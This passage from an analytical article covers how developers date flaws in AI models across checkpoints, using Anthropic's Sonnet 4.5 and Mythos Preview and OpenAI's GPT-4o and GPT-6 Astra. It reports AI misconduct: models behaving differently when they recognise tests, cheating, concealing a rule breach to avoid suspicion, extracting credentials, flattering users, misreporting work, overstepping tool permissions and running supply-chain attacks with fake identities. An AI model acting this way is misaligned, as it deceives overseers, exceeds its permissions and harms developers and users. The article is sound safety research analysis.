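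Anthropic also repeated the suppression on the earlier checkpoint, which few other comparisons have done. This checkpoint mentioned tests less often than the final model and occasionally misbehaved even without steering. Suppressing almost any of the directions eliminated its mentions of tests. Harmful actions increased more than in the final model, and in some cases became more common than in Claude Sonnet 4.

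Steering away from a direction changes a model's activations even where the feature is inactive, so this result alone does not prove that the earlier checkpoint was using these features. The researchers also measured the four features in 1,000 unsteered answers from the checkpoint, ten for each honeypot. The features' activity distinguished moderately well between answers that mentioned a test and those that did not. Among answers that did not mention a test, it predicted slightly better than chance which were harmful. The earlier checkpoint therefore had the features, and they were probably already affecting its behaviour a little.

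Anthropic similarly thinks the ability to recognise tests may have been present near the start of post-training, and that later training made the recognition more prominent. It also cites the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, which found that Sonnet 4.5 was not especially good at recognising tests when asked to, compared with earlier models.

An L1 crosscoder could have listed the features as exclusive to the final model, making the same change look like the addition of something new.

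If a developer went back to the early checkpoint because it considered test recognition a serious flaw, the model would mention tests less, but it would still have the features and would behave slightly worse on the honeypots. Further training could also strengthen the recognition again. Anthropic writes that the synthetic honeypots closely resembled scenarios it had used in training, and the model may have learned to use the features so much from those scenarios.

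The comparison found no deception or secrecy features among those that had changed, though Anthropic describes the experiments as "far from airtight". It ranked features using averages over all tokens, which hide rare activity, and it could not detect a feature equally active in both checkpoints. The result is some evidence that post-training did not make deception much more common on these texts, but not that the earlier checkpoint was free of it.

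### Claude Mythos Preview and its base model

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview compares the model with its base model more directly. Versions of Mythos Preview had sometimes pursued tasks in ways the user would not have wanted. In one case, the model lacked the credentials it needed to sign a code change, so it tried to extract them from the memory of another running program.

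To test whether such behaviour came from post-training, the researchers took transcripts of the post-trained model misbehaving and cut each off just before the harmful action. They then had both the base model and the post-trained model continue from there. Cheating on tasks and overeager actions were more common after post-training. Deception or concealment and destructive actions were somewhat less common, so the base model already had these tendencies at least as strongly as the post-trained model.

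Cutting the transcripts this way corrects for differences in how often the models get a chance to cheat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the later model gets far enough to cheat in 40% of tasks and the earlier one in only 4%, and that each cheats in half of those. Ordinary testing would give cheating rates of 20% and 2%. Starting both models at the point where they could cheat would give 50% for each, which shows that training changed how often the chance came up but not the tendency to cheat.

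The method can also make a base model look worse than it is, because base models continue text in the style they are given and the first part of a transcript may already contain hints of misconduct. Anthropic adds that a base model's natural behaviour in long coding tasks is hard to define.

The researchers had little success explaining the changes with features. The effect of steering with a feature often changed during post-training, and they found no clear correlation between a feature's effect on behaviour and the change in its activity. This weakens the rollback argument, which relies on a feature doing much the same thing in both checkpoints. A simple search of the training data for characteristic phrases and commands sometimes worked better, and found data that had directly reinforced very similar behaviour. This could be a more practical way for developers to date a flaw, since training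 records should show which checkpoints came before the data.

One experiment also shows how steering a candidate could give false reassurance. When the researchers strongly amplified a feature for unsafe and risky code, the model stopped searching for credentials because it declined the task as unsafe. Suppressing the feature also stopped the search, but the model then worked on the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, moderate steering made the misconduct more common, while stronger steering led to refusals. A developer who tried only strong steering on a rollback candidate would see a refusal and might wrongly conclude that the candidate was sound. Testing a range of strengths would avoid this mistake.

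Early versions of Mythos Preview also hid their mistakes, but Anthropic had not seen the final version do so. In a few rare transcripts, early versions broke a rule and then covered it up. In one, the model had been told not to read certain database records that contained the answer to its task. It came across the answer by accident, submitted it without saying so, and widened its margin of error so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight". Features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active as it did this. Going back to an earlier checkpoint to fix some other problem could therefore have reintroduced the cover-ups.

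### Later models, compared mostly by behaviour

Anthropic has since repeatedly suppressed test recognition in its audits. According to a third-party summary, longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, this suppression increased deception more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models, and Anthropic released the model before it fully understood why. If that is right, a clean behavioural record is somewhat less reassuring for Opus 4.7 than for its predecessors.

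Anthropic's (2026) published summaries for its autumn models compare their behaviour with that of earlier models. In about 4,100 simulated sessions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 did better than Claude Sonnet 5 on seven of eight kinds of misleading behaviour. It did worse on a test of whether a model will state something it believes is false under pressure. Another test used records of training exercises in which Claude had concealed code changes from the program that graded it. Asked to summarise the work, Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the concealed changes 96.2% of the time, more often than most of the other models tested. Whether the earlier model appears more honest therefore depends on the test.

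### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model flattered users and encouraged their doubts and impulses. Before the withdrawal began, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, blamed "the last couple of" updates for the model's sycophancy. If more than one update was responsible, the version before the last update already had part of the flaw, and comparing it with the updated version would have shown only what the last update added.

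OpenAI's fuller explanation, published on 2 May, concerned training and testing. The company thought that several changes together, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The tendency to flatter therefore probably existed before the update, and reverting to the earlier version restored whatever had been limiting it.

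OpenAI's release tests did not include one for sycophancy, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company therefore had no past scores that could show when the problem started. Its explanation does not mention comparing the two versions' internals. Returning quickly to the earlier version was still sensible, because people had already been using it and the main need was to stop an obvious problem.

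### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

The second decision came before the faulty model was released. On 28 September 2026, CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, stayed in service.

According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the model showed more deception in internal tests than earlier models. It misreported what it had and had not done, and used outside tools and services without asking. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted* also mentions improvements, including better writing, more ability to handle complex jobs alone and less "model laziness". Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between respecting limits and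 continuing to work when a task gets hard. Perhaps the training that made the model more persistent also made it more willing to overstep limits.

Jain's reasons were all results of behavioural tests, and none of these reports mentions a comparison of the models' internals. OpenAI had not yet found the root cause, but it had decided to keep the base model and, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*, to put it through more reinforcement learning for future models. The company was in effect going back to the end of pre-training without knowing whether the flaw had arisen before then.

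Evidence from outside OpenAI suggests that GPT-6 Astra had a related flaw. AISI tested the model before release in a simulation, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model sometimes attacked software outside the scope of its task. It created fake identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. It still did so occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits explicit.

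OpenAI's safety overview, however, reports that in the company's own tests GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic workplace settings. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the number of serious flags in a simulation of 54,218 tasks.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
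|---|---|---|---|
| AISI: runs with a completed supply chain attack | 0% | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI: serious flags in workplace tasks | – | 73 | 34 |

Both results can be correct because they measure different things. Even within OpenAI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra was flagged less often overall but more often for searching for credentials. In AISI's tests, it often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It then received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

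### What behaviour can show about a flaw's age

AISI's figures appear to show unsanctioned attacks starting with GPT-5.6 Sol and becoming common with GPT-6 Astra. An earlier AISI exercise confirms that the tendency did not begin with GPT-6 Astra. It tested seven models over 122 runs on simulated computer networks. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that AISI documented 19 unsanctioned actions, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. A behavioural record like this can firmly establish that a flaw is at least as old as the model that showed it.

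The zero for GPT-5.5 is harder to interpret, because a model that rarely attacks could also score zero. The other two percentages are consistent with 3 and 14 attacks in 48 runs. If GPT-5.5 also had 48 runs, a model that attacks 3% of the time would have a 23% chance of showing no attacks, and one that attacks 6% of the time would have a 5% chance. More runs without an attack would narrow the range of plausible attack rates, but no number of runs could rule out every rate above zero.

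The figures also count completed attacks, which require skill as well as willingness. An older model might be equally willing but fail to write working malicious code, or never think of using a fake identity. It would score zero, and further training in programming could then lead it to carry out attacks without making it any more willing. Testers could separate willingness from skill by counting attempts as well as successes, or by cutting off GPT-6 Astra's transcripts just before an attack and having GPT-5.5 continue them.

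A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is in a simulation, which AISI considers the main limitation of its results. It might become more careful, as Sonnet 4.5 seems to have done, or less careful because nobody can get hurt. If two versions differ in how readily they detect simulations, that may explain part of the difference between their scores.

Developers can run new tests on old checkpoints. AISI used previous incidents to design its scenarios, then tested models of different ages on them. OpenAI could similarly test every saved version of GPT-4o for sycophancy, even though it had no such test at the time. This would show when flattery became common, but a checkpoint that passed could still have the flaw in dormant form.

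The most useful GPT-6.1 Astra checkpoint to test is probably the base model, since OpenAI plans to build on it again. The method used for Claude Mythos Preview would be a reasonable start. OpenAI could take the transcripts in which GPT-6.1 Astra misled its testers, cut them off just before the deception, and count how often the base model continues in the same way. If the base model did so about as often as GPT-6.1 Astra, another round of reinforcement learning would start from a model that already tended to deceive.
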